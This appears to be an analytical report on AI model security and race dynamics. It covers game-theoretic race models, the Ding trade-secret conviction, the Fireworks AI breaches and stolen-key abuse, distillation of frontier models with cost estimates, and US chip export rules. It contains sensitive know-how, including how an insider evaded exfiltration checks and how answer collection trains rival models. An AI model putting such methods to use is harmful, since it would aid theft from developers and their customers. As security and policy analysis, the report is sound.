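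*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares two extremes to argue that better security could speed the race. If anyone could steal any model, nobody would gain much by training one, and only a philanthropist would pay for it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build AGI (a system with general human-level ability) could dominate the rest, so everyone would have reason to invest and hurry. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses similar reasoning to argue that states should expect somewhat less from racing than its advocates promise, because spies can take away much of a lead even without stealing any weights.

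*Hot Take* also acknowledges that, if theft removes the reward, it is hard to explain why investors gave OpenAI $40 billion in a single funding round when a capable state could probably steal its models. Part of the answer may be that a government that copies a model for its own use barely affects the owner's sales. Banerjee's point about costs also suggests that a public copy would struggle to compete. The formula therefore applies much better to a contest between states than to one between companies, and security at commercial developers may have little effect on how hard they race for customers.

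The formula also assumes that racers know how likely theft is. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) describes role-playing games in which theft of weights or technical secrets was one of the most common events. It often surprised the leading players late in the game, after they had failed to secure their systems. Racers who don't expect theft will race as hard as if their models were safe, so weak security does nothing to slow them.

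### Chips, caution and third parties

"Equally placed" is a strong assumption, because the loser still needs chips to run what it has stolen. Suppose theft leaves the original winner with 70 and the loser with −10, since the winner can run many more copies. The stake is 94 when q is 0.8 and 143 when q is 0.1. Security still raises the stake, but by about half instead of a factor of 4.5. Theft makes less difference to who comes out ahead when the gap in chips is bigger.

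Distillation narrows that gap a little. The Cipher Brief points out that DeepSeek moved reasoning skills from its large R1 model into smaller, cheaper ones, and that a Chinese developer could do the same with stolen American weights. A small copy would lose some ability but run on fewer chips.

A different reply is that a developer with a secure lead can use it to be more cautious. Suppose the leader needs eight months at full speed to build its next generation of models, and a rival with the stolen current model could do it in ten at the earliest. The leader then has about two months for extra testing. If the rival has to spend a year building its own equivalent of the current model first, the leader has 14 months for testing or negotiation. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on verifying limits to AI development, makes the same general point that a lead gives time to respond, because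 a follower first has to close it.

The leader doesn't have to spend the time that way. In *winning arms races*, Gwern presses people who want to win the race to explain what they would do next. They might attack the rival's projects, share the technology, or enjoy a year of fast economic growth until the rival catches up. He also asks why anyone should trust the people in charge by then to carry out the plan.

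A developer's caution also reassures rivals only if they can see it. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, from UChicago News, describes a University of Chicago model which implies that when one firm can convincingly commit to slower and safer development, its competitors should slow down too. A developer that hides everything it does will struggle to make that commitment convincing.

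The follower's choices also matter. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that must decide whether to use a risky technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the two states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use the technology unless it catches up. Theft is a quick way to catch up, which counts in favour of security. But *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side, because people who were behind chose unsafe development more often. A rival kept behind by good security may therefore become desperate and cut corners even if the leader is careful, although an experiment with volunteers is weak evidence of how governments would behave.

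Theft also puts models in the hands of people who were never in the race. A thief may sell the weights or lose them to another thief. Banerjee adds that an activist might publish them on principle, while a state probably would not, because it would harm its diplomatic relations if the theft became known. *Hot Take* concedes that the case for security is much stronger for anyone worried mainly about misuse. The formula for the stake omits this risk because it counts only two players. One published copy of a model like Mythos Preview, without its filters, could do more damage than a somewhat less intense race would prevent.

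The timing of security may matter more than whether it is good or bad on balance. Suppose a developer builds a model that greatly speeds AI research, a rival steals it, and only then does a government impose strong security. Both sides now have the same starting point, neither can steal the next model, and both have the most to gain from winning. If the security had come earlier, the leader would at least have kept its lead. So if strong security is coming sooner or later, the concern that it speeds the race gives little reason to delay it.

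### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early and influential formal model of an AI race. The model does not include theft, but it helps to show where theft would matter.

Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so taking precautions slows a team down. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works. Armstrong and colleagues call e the enmity between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race if µ is large, but a team can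 get ahead by cutting safety if µ is small.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. If two teams know each other's capabilities and one is ahead by Δ, the follower can overtake a leader with safety level s only by cutting its own to just under s − Δ. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader's AI works with probability s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to 1 if Δ/e is greater than 1.

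Theft during development makes this race more dangerous. With a lead of 0.4 and full enmity, the leader's safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. If the follower steals an unfinished model and halves the lead, safety falls to 0.2. The prospect of theft after development makes the race safer, because losing is less painful when everyone expects the loser to steal the finished AI. If this lowers enmity to 0.5 while the lead stays at 0.4, safety rises to 0.8. In practice the two kinds of theft are hard to separate, because a developer uses one finished model to build the next.

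The best-known result concerns what teams know about capability. Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, not even their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. The table shows what their formulas give for two teams.

| Enmity e | Weight of capability µ | Chance of disaster if teams know nothing | If each knows only its own capability | If all know everyone's |
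|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

In this table, risk is always lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, but a developer does have some idea of its own abilities. Security that keeps out spies moves a race from the last column to the one before it. That lowers the risk when capability counts for a lot, makes no difference in the third row, and raises the risk in the bottom row, where enmity is moderate and a team can gain a lot by cutting safety.

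The model is much simpler than a real race. Each team chooses once, teams cannot watch each other and respond or make agreements, and every team has the same enmity towards every other. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which is one of the ways they suggest of reducing enmity.

### Whether rivals fear more when they cannot see

Opponents of secrecy worry that states will race because each fears the other may be ahead, a fear the model leaves out. Two states with equally good AI might each think there is a 30% chance that the other is far ahead. If being far behind would be terrible, each will invest more. Each then notices the other's extra spending and takes it as a bad sign. If they could see each other's AI models, neither would need to begin this extra spending. Some people conclude that the safest arrangement is for the major powers to have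 access to one another's models, by theft if necessary.

The teams that Armstrong and colleagues model know the true range of capabilities and weigh each possibility by its probability, so ignorance doesn't make them plan for the worst. A government might well react with more alarm.

A country that steals a model to see what it can do also gains the model's capabilities and help in building the next one. The usual comparison with nuclear weapons therefore fits badly, because a country can count its rival's warheads, which helps to prevent needless building, without acquiring any.

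In *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) find that states which learn about each other's capabilities may compete less if they discover that they are far apart, and more if they discover that they are close. They also find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead brings a large advantage. A high chance of theft would make a small lead less decisive, so this result somewhat supports the claim that security intensifies racing.

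Later models of the race let the competitors watch each other over time. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance until they choose to stop, and can't restart. Going further raises profits but also the risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. When the risk is high enough, each firm wants to stop only if the other stops too. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, neither goes beyond a definite point. But if they find out too slowly, they may race until disaster is certain, because a firm that stops alone can't expect its rival to follow in time.

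Faster detection does not always help, however. If each firm is unsure whether the other is rational or would race on regardless, quick detection means that it loses little by waiting for the other to stop first. At middling levels of trust, the temptation to wait can keep both from stopping early when they otherwise would have, and only still faster detection restores the early stop.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety work could catch up. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study when two firms would do this without a government forcing them. In their model, the firms can change speed at any time, and disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's capability passes a steadily rising safety threshold. The firms race if the risk is low, but they can hold each other back if it is high.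 Slowing down is harder to sustain when a firm can hide a new capability until it deploys it, because the longer it waits to deploy, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival can respond.

The firms in both models can watch but not copy each other. Stealing test results does little more than shorten the delay, but stealing the weights also gives the thief part of the lead. To reassure its rivals without arming them, a developer would have to let them learn what its models can do while keeping the files secure, for example by letting them test a model through an online service. The rivals would then have to work out whether this was the developer's best model and whether the developer had weakened it for the test.

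## Recorded thefts and copying: the Ding conviction, the Fireworks breaches and the distillation campaigns

The *International AI Safety Report* states that no theft of a model's weights had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because the owner may not notice the copying and a company that does notice may not disclose it. A state that stole weights would also have strong reason to keep the theft secret.

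In November 2026 Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, disclosed a breach close to such a case, in which hackers had accessed "incomplete models" belonging to a few of its customers. Other documented incidents involve things easier to take than a frontier developer's weights: engineering documents, access keys and the models' answers.

### Linwei Ding and Google's hardware secrets

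In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the Justice Department, he took more than 2,000 pages about the computing systems Google uses to train and run its AI models. The pages covered the design of Google's TPUs and GPU machines, its custom network cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer.

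Ding's job gave him access to the documents. According to the indictment, he copied text from them into the Notes program on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. He did this for about a year from May 2022. Converting the notes helped him avoid Google's automatic checks for files leaving its network.

Soon after the uploads began, a Chinese start-up offered Ding the post of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He later founded his own company in Shanghai and told investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Google employed him throughout. It noticed an upload in December 2023, but Ding assured an investigator that he had kept nothing. Google reviewed his earlier activity only after learning that he had presented his company to investors in Beijing. By then he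 had resigned and booked a one-way flight to China.

Ding's lawyers argued that thousands of Google employees could open the documents, so Google had not really kept them secret. The jury disagreed. The law allows up to 15 years in prison for each espionage count and 10 for each theft count.

A jury verdict is better tested than a company's complaint, because the defence can examine the documents and question the witnesses. The verdict against Ding establishes that he took the material and that he intended or knew that doing so would benefit the Chinese government. A conviction for economic espionage does not require proof that the government asked him to take it or that anyone built the supercomputer. Anyone who received the documents would still have needed chips, engineers and a lot of time.

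Ding's method would not have worked for model weights, because a 500-gigabyte file cannot be pasted into a note-taking program. But the case shows how long a trusted employee could copy secrets from one of the world's most capable technology companies before the company noticed.

### Two breaches at Fireworks AI

Hackers broke into Fireworks's systems twice in October 2026. The company has more than 10,000 customers. It mostly serves openly available models, and customers can train their own versions on its machines.

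Fireworks discovered the first breach on 6 October. Someone had used the company's internal credentials to get into some customer accounts and read their environment variables, the settings where a program keeps its passwords and access keys. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026), an article on a wave of such attacks, says Fireworks initially found no evidence of access to models, training data or customers' queries.

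The second breach began on 23 October, when criminals attacked an outside cloud company that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). The next day they used that company's systems to reach the machines and run their own program. Fireworks noticed the same day.

On 9 November Fireworks published a fuller notice, which took back some of its early reassurance.

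| Breach | First account | Account of 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Secrets stored for evaluation jobs, with no sign of access to models | Account and billing information and, for a few accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" |
| 24 October | – | Internal Fireworks data, invoices, payment history, datasets and other AI-related data |

Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, is the source of the words about incomplete models and ties them to the first breach. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, a summary on the Chinese news site DoNews, lists "unfinished model weights" without saying which breach exposed them. The Russian business magazine Инк simply lists model weights. All three describe the same notice, so their agreement confirms little beyond Fireworks' own admission.

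"Incomplete" could mean that the customers had not finished training the models, or that the hackers had not finished copying them. A half-trained model still runs, though usually less well than the finished one, while a partly copied one may not run at all. 杨 mentions fragments of datasets alongside the models, which slightly favours the second reading. On the other hand, the hackers had time to copy a whole model, since 500 gigabytes takes a little over an hour to transfer at one gigabit per second.

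On either reading, this was not the theft of a frontier model. If the customers were adapting open models, a thief could have downloaded most of the files' contents for free. The only new material would be what the customer had added, such as skill at sorting a particular firm's documents, and perhaps some private data that the model had memorised. If a business customer's partly trained model counts, there has probably been an acknowledged theft of weights since December 2025. That theft would be weak evidence of how well OpenAI or Anthropic protects its own weights.

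Fireworks had a motive to play down the breaches, so its admissions are more credible than its reassurances. It says it keeps no customer prompts or answers by default on its main services and has no evidence that any leaked. That may well be true, but it had also found no evidence of access to models in October.

### Access keys and other people's chips

The hackers who breached Fireworks were probably not trying to steal models. Fireworks blamed the first breach on a financially motivated group and linked the breaches to LLMjacking, in which hackers steal the keys to a company's AI accounts and use the models at the company's expense or sell the access.

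The security firm Wiz counted at least 14 AI developer platforms that reported incidents between October and early November. It found no shared vulnerability and too little evidence to blame a single group. Infobae describes two cases that Wiz traced from the theft of a key to the resulting charges. In both, someone tried the key within half an hour of taking it. In the first, a few dozen calls a day followed, apparently to check that the key still worked. On the fourth day the thieves made about 800,000 calls in 30 hours to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, and about 90% succeeded. The second key turned up a week later in what looked like a resale operation, which made 1.7 million calls in 13 hours, more than a million of them successful.

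Together the two cases cost over $100,000 at list prices. Greig reports that investigators at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day, and totals of up to $1 million before the victim shut off access.

A thief with a stolen key thus doesn't need to find chips to run the model, which is the main problem for someone who steals weights. The model runs at full speed on the provider's hardware, and the victim pays for each answer. This also avoids Banerjee's objection that a thief could never sell a copied model as cheaply as its owner does. However, the provider's filters still apply, and access ends when someone cancels the key.

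A stolen access key may also expose more than an AI model. The attackers stole a key that the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks and used it to reach one of Cursor's internal systems, where they found data containing another credential. On 29 October they used that credential to put a fake copy of Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming assistant, in Cursor's marketplace for add-ons. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen Fireworks AI credential*, says the fake stayed there for about 11 hours. It exposed up to 5,000 developers to an attempt to install a backdoor, a hidden way into their machines. Uber, another Fireworks customer, had to warn nearly 150,000 drivers about stolen personal data, according to Инк.

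An AI developer might be careful with its own machines and still lose control of a model through a supplier. That seems to have happened in April 2026 with a much more sensitive model.

### The reported access to Mythos Preview

Anthropic had limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected defenders. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that members of a private online forum had gained access to it through an outside vendor. The technology news site Techzine repeated the report with the caveat "if true", which is reasonable because the claim depends on Bloomberg's sources.

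Even if the report is correct, nobody took the weights. The forum's members would have been using the model on hardware that Anthropic or a cloud company controlled, and Anthropic could cut them off once it found them. They could not copy the model or retrain it to remove its refusals.

Even brief access to Mythos Preview was worth a lot. Anthropic's search for flaws in OpenBSD had cost less than $20,000. A thief who ran up $100,000 of unnoticed use on a stolen key, as happened on the worst days Mandiant saw, could have done five such searches. There is no public sign that forum members did this. The incident mainly weakens the idea that a developer can give defenders a head start by choosing its users carefully, because each of those users has employees and suppliers through whom access can leak.

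### How answers become training data

A paying customer can distil a model without having its weights or a stolen key. The customer writes a large set of questions, sends them to the strong "teacher" model, throws out the poor answers and trains a weaker "student" model on the rest.

Suppose that the developer sends a prompt x and gets back an answer of T tokens, y₁ to y_T. The student reads the prompt and, at each position, gives a probability to every token that might come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce this loss:

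loss = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})]

Here p is the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher wrote. A token adds about 2.3 to the loss if the student gave it 10%, and about 0.7 if the student gave it 50%. Over many examples, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written. The calculation is the same as in ordinary pre-training, with the teacher's answers in place of web pages.

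A company can distil its own model better than an outsider can, because it can see the probability the teacher gave to every possible token. For example, the teacher might give 60% to one word, 30% to a second and 10% to a third. An outside customer usually sees only the chosen word and has to ask many times to learn about the others, which is one reason to collect answers in large numbers.

A developer collecting a teacher model's answers can also keep only the best ones. If the teacher solves a difficult programming problem on 20% of attempts, the chance of at least one correct solution in ten attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A developer with an automatic test can therefore collect correct solutions to most problems of that kind, even though the teacher usually fails. A student model trained on those solutions may be more reliable on such problems than the teacher's raw answers would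 suggest. This filtering works much less well for essays or legal advice, where no test can quickly pick out the good answers.

Chinese researchers have openly described several projects of this kind. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for an investigation published in Khaleej Times as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In November 2024 a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had GPT-4o mini translate them, and compiled 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further. Alibaba researchers wrote in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in languages other than Chinese, refined and scored it, and trained smaller Qwen models on the result.

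In a February 2026 paper by researchers at the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan, GPT-4o wrote plans for dividing a programming problem among several AI agents, and a smaller model learned how to organise the work from those plans rather than from answers. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is being able to use the result of one expensive query repeatedly. The developer pays for the answer once and can use it to train any number of later models.

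### What distillation costs and what it leaves out

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The two LLMjacking cases that Wiz traced came to about six cents per successful call. As a rough estimate, 16 million exchanges at that price would cost a little under $1 million.

Training on the exchanges is cheaper still. If each is 1,000 tokens long, they total 16 billion tokens. DeepSeek used 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens to train V3, so one pass through 16 billion would take about 2,900 chip-hours. At DeepSeek's assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost less than $6,000. If the exchanges were ten times as long, it would cost about $58,000. The full V3 run, by comparison, cost about $5.6 million.

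These low figures explain the appeal of distillation, but they leave out the cost of pre-training the student model. A model must read, write and program fairly well before 16 billion tokens of good answers can help it much, and it gets that ability from pre-training, which is far more expensive. Distillation saves a developer much of the work of finding out how to turn a pre-trained model into a good assistant or programmer, but the developer still needs chips for pre-training and for serving customers afterwards.

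The student model also learns only what its examples contain. Reuters concludes that distillation cannot reproduce all of a leading model's abilities, though it can preserve selected skills in a smaller system that is cheaper to run. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too much could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for someone else's next breakthrough. Distilling today's Claude does not capture the next version, which an intruder who stays inside Anthropic's network might also obtain.

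Copying dangerous skills is also harder because someone who collects answers as a customer gets only what the filters let through. Opus 4.8 usually answers hacking requests in place of Claude Fable 5.1, so a student model trained on Fable 5.1's replies should learn little about hacking that it could not learn from Opus 4.8. But the filters allow ordinary programming, and getting much better at programming may also make a student somewhat better at attack, as seems to have happened with Mythos Preview. The student's developer then decides what safeguards to put on it.

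### The accusations

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, which averaged nearly 700 exchanges each. Spreading the work across many accounts keeps any one of them from looking unusual. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within a day.

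Anthropic can see what the accounts asked, how they paid and which internet addresses they used, but not what happened to the answers afterwards. The volume of calls alone doesn't show distillation, since an apparent resale operation made 1.7 million calls in 13 hours without any sign of training a model. The case depends on the pattern of the questions and on who was behind the accounts, and Anthropic has not published the records that would let others check. It also competes with the three companies and campaigns for tighter limits on chip sales to China, so it benefits if people believe the accusation, which may still be true.

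The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much a developer gained, because a small set of well-chosen questions about reasoning could improve a model more than millions of routine ones. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are only about 1% of the total, but 14 times as many examples as the Shanghai team used.

The US government has taken up the companies' complaint. The White House issued a memo on distillation in April. In September the National Security Agency, the cyber defence agency CISA and the FBI jointly warned that Chinese AI companies were distilling American frontier models. The agencies treat distillation as an attack meant to capture a model's outputs, understand its reasoning and train another model, according to *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026).

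Three agencies are more credible than one competitor, and they may have intelligence that companies lack. But the traffic runs through the companies' servers, so the agencies probably rely on the companies for much of the evidence. The warning also supports measures the government was already considering. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had threatened sanctions and additions to the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American firms need a licence to supply.

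The documents that Reuters collected are useful because they come from the Chinese side and weren't written to support an American complaint. They show that researchers and companies trained models on the outputs of OpenAI's systems, that companies have developed software to automate the process, and that some workers specialise in preparing the material. This makes it quite believable that Chinese developers distil on a large scale, but the documents can't confirm Anthropic's particular claims, such as the 24,000 fake accounts. Researchers who name their teacher model in a published paper are hardly hiding it, and the published examples are small and use older models.

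### The replies

American and Chinese officials discussed distillation in Chengdu in July. According to a US official who knew about the meeting, the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard way to develop AI and said it was open to acting against conduct that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no definite commitments. Khaleej Times reports that China's internet regulator, its industry ministry, Alibaba, Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University did not respond to Reuters' questions.

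When *Nature* published DeepSeek's paper on the R1 model in 2025, the company denied having trained R1 on reasoning copied from OpenAI's models. It said the underlying V3 model had been trained on web pages, some of which contained text generated by OpenAI's models. That is plausible, because the web now contains so much of this text that any developer who collects pages in bulk will pick some up. But it doesn't address Anthropic's later accusation, which concerns accounts opened deliberately.

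The Chinese government encourages distillation. In January 2026 eight agencies issued a policy on AI in manufacturing that supports training, fine-tuning and distilling models for industry. But the policy documents do not tell companies to distil American models, and a factory that wants a small model to inspect welds could distil it from a Chinese model. The government seems mainly to want cheap AI that runs on few chips. Some Chinese developers have asked the industry regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ends and organised collection begins, which suggests they don't think the answer is obvious.

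Distillation is legal in itself, and developers everywhere use it, mostly on their own models. The dispute is about distilling another company's model without permission. OpenAI's terms restrict using its outputs to build competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's forbid training competing systems without its consent. A customer who ignores these terms breaks a contract, which is usually a matter for a civil court.

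Whether distillation counts as theft depends on what the collector takes and how. American law gives no copyright to text that a machine wrote by itself, and an answer is hard to call a trade secret once the company has sold it to a customer. The case for theft is stronger when a provider hides the model's reasoning and someone extracts it by deception, or when the collector uses false identities, stolen keys or accounts from countries the provider doesn't serve. Those acts can be wrong whatever the collector does with the answers. Bessent drew the same distinction when he aimed his threat at covert campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft".

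Critics of the American companies also point out that they trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. This makes the companies' complaint look a little selective. But the security argument is that a lead that depends on expensive research is shorter if a rival can buy the results for a few cents an answer, and that would apply equally if every developer had paid for every book.

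### How much the copying has helped

American and Chinese sources disagree about how much distillation has contributed to China's progress in AI. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have caught up as far as they have. Two people who know how Chinese developers work said it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three spoke anonymously, and each side has an interest in having its account believed.

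The number of chip-hours spent on distillation doesn't show how much it helps, because training on good answers takes few chip-hours either way. A better test is how developers fare when they can no longer get those answers. American companies have been getting better at detecting and blocking distillation, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports some early effects. The Chinese company Z.AI planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion weights, in November 2026 but had not done so by the 26th. One person familiar with the matter attributed the delay partly to safeguards against distillation.

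That account comes from one anonymous source and concerns one model, and large models are often late for other reasons. The same source said that new US rules on renting chips abroad, which took effect on 19 November, could push the release into early 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to become a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. That delay would come from a shortage of chips, not a shortage of other models' answers to train on. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4, with 750 billion weights, on 23 November. It says a new design lets the model match others three or four times its size. If the claim holds up, it would support the view that credits Chinese engineering.

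The evidence so far suggests that losing access to American models' outputs slows a Chinese developer down but doesn't stop it. If so, distillation gives some months of progress to a company that already has good engineers and enough chips, and little to anyone without them.

Blocking distillation may also make theft more attractive. While a rival can buy most of what it wants through an ordinary account, stealing the weights brings only a modest extra gain at a much greater risk. Once the provider closes those accounts, the rival has more to gain from stealing the weights, so the developer has more reason to expect attempts.

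## Megaspeed and chips abroad: obtaining hardware by diversion, rental or capture

Since 2022 the US government has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China. Chinese companies can get around the restrictions by having chips diverted through an intermediary or by renting chips that stay abroad. American investigators suspect the Singapore company Megaspeed of diversion, though some of reporters' findings look more like rental.

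### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed began in 2023 as a spin-off from a Chinese gaming company and called itself an official Nvidia cloud partner. By November 2025 it and its affiliates had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, more than any other buyer in South-East Asia, according to Bloomberg figures cited in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. If each chip cost $40,000, including its share of the server, that would be about 115,000 chips.

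Part of the group's money came from Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models. In 2024 Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, lent money to Megaspeed through Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. Speedmatrix pledged its entire business as security and had assets of about $2.1 billion at the end of that year, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The Business Times also cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

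US authorities opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and a month later Nvidia put the company on an internal "no sell" list, according to the official timeline in Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The Justice Department later took the lead in the criminal investigation. But Commerce took another 17 months to put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

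According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), news broke in November 2026 that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom US authorities suspect of being a Chinese spy. Jensen Huang resigned. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Nvidia had known its client and complained that Megaspeed was still not on the US blacklist. On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex, Speedmatrix and four related companies to the list, and Nvidia reinstated Jensen Huang the same day.

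| Claim | Who makes it | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Megaspeed sent restricted chips to China | US investigators suspect it | Under criminal investigation; Megaspeed says it complies with US law |
| The seven companies pose a significant risk of diversion | Commerce Department | An official finding about risk, which Alibaba disputes for Apex |
| Apex has a financial claim on Speedmatrix | Corporate filings | Documented, and not diversion in itself |
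| Alice Huang spied for China | US authorities suspect it | Unproven; China calls it groundless |
| Nvidia influenced how Commerce handled the case | Democrats in the House of Representatives are investigating | No finding |

The listing is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Fakti.bg's *Nvidia scandal widens* notes that it is a trade measure and does not prove a crime. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports that Commerce described no specific violation by Apex and cited a risk that the companies were "or could become" involved in diversion. A company could meet that test without having done anything wrong. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and promises to use every legal means. Another of the seven, MSFusion, had already denied any ownership link with Megaspeed.

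The claim that Alice Huang spied for China adds little to the case about chips. Even if true, it would not show that any chips went there, and someone can smuggle chips without being a spy. Nvidia's board said Jensen Huang's return posed no risk to national security, but it was assessing its own chief executive.

People also disagree about how much effect the listing will have. Chris McGuire, a former White House official who worked on export controls, says it will barely affect Megaspeed's access to Nvidia's chips. Most are made in Taiwan, and Commerce left out the Footnote 4 designation, which extends a listing to foreign-made goods that depend on American technology. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* replies that a separate rule already requires Megaspeed to get a licence for advanced AI chips wherever they are made, and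 that after the listing Commerce will presume it should refuse one. That seems right for the best chips, though leaving out Footnote 4 may matter for weaker ones.

### Using a chip without importing it

A company in Beijing can train a model without bringing any chips into China. It can rent a few thousand chips in Johor, send its code and training data there over the internet, and download the finished weights after months of computing.

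Export law mainly governs the movement of goods, so for years renting out computing power looked legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, had advised that supplying computing power was not an export, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) recounts that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips. Some of those chips probably went on to China, but operators had little reason to smuggle chips they could apparently rent out legally.

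BIS now says some of this rental was illegal all along. A 2023 rule requires a licence to export advanced chips for a company headquartered in China, even if the chips go to a third country. In May, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) repeated that the rule covers Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. In November, BIS added that the rule covers chips in someone else's data centre if a Chinese company uses more than half the centre's computing power.

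That could matter a lot in the Megaspeed case. If Alibaba was the main user of a Speedmatrix data centre, BIS could call the arrangement a violation even if every chip stayed in Malaysia. Alibaba has said that Apex never diverted chips, but that wouldn't rule out this kind of violation. Alibaba could reply, however, that BIS was telling the industry something quite different at the time.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

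Under the new rule, anyone who supplies advanced chips to a foreign data centre needs a licence if they know that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". These are companies with their headquarters, or their ultimate parent's headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran.

That figure comes from multiplying each chip's speed by the length in bits of the numbers it works on, then adding up the results. An Nvidia H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it counts for 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units. The threshold is crossed by 758 H100s, or by five racks of GB200 chips. At the price assumed above, Megaspeed's imports came to around 150 times that number of H100s.

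- **Data-centre operators** need a licence too if they start serving these customers with chips they already have. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips installed years ago can need one if their use changes.
- **Middlemen** don't remove the need for a licence. It applies if a third company rents the chips and uses them to train or run a model for a Chinese one.
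- **Sellers** must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns them. If the data centre won't say, BIS presumes that the seller knew of a violation unless the seller resolves the doubt first.
- **Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil** need a licence whatever the chips are for, unless the recipient is an American company or belongs to one. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for approved companies.

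The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content to shoppers and social-media users. It also does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported.

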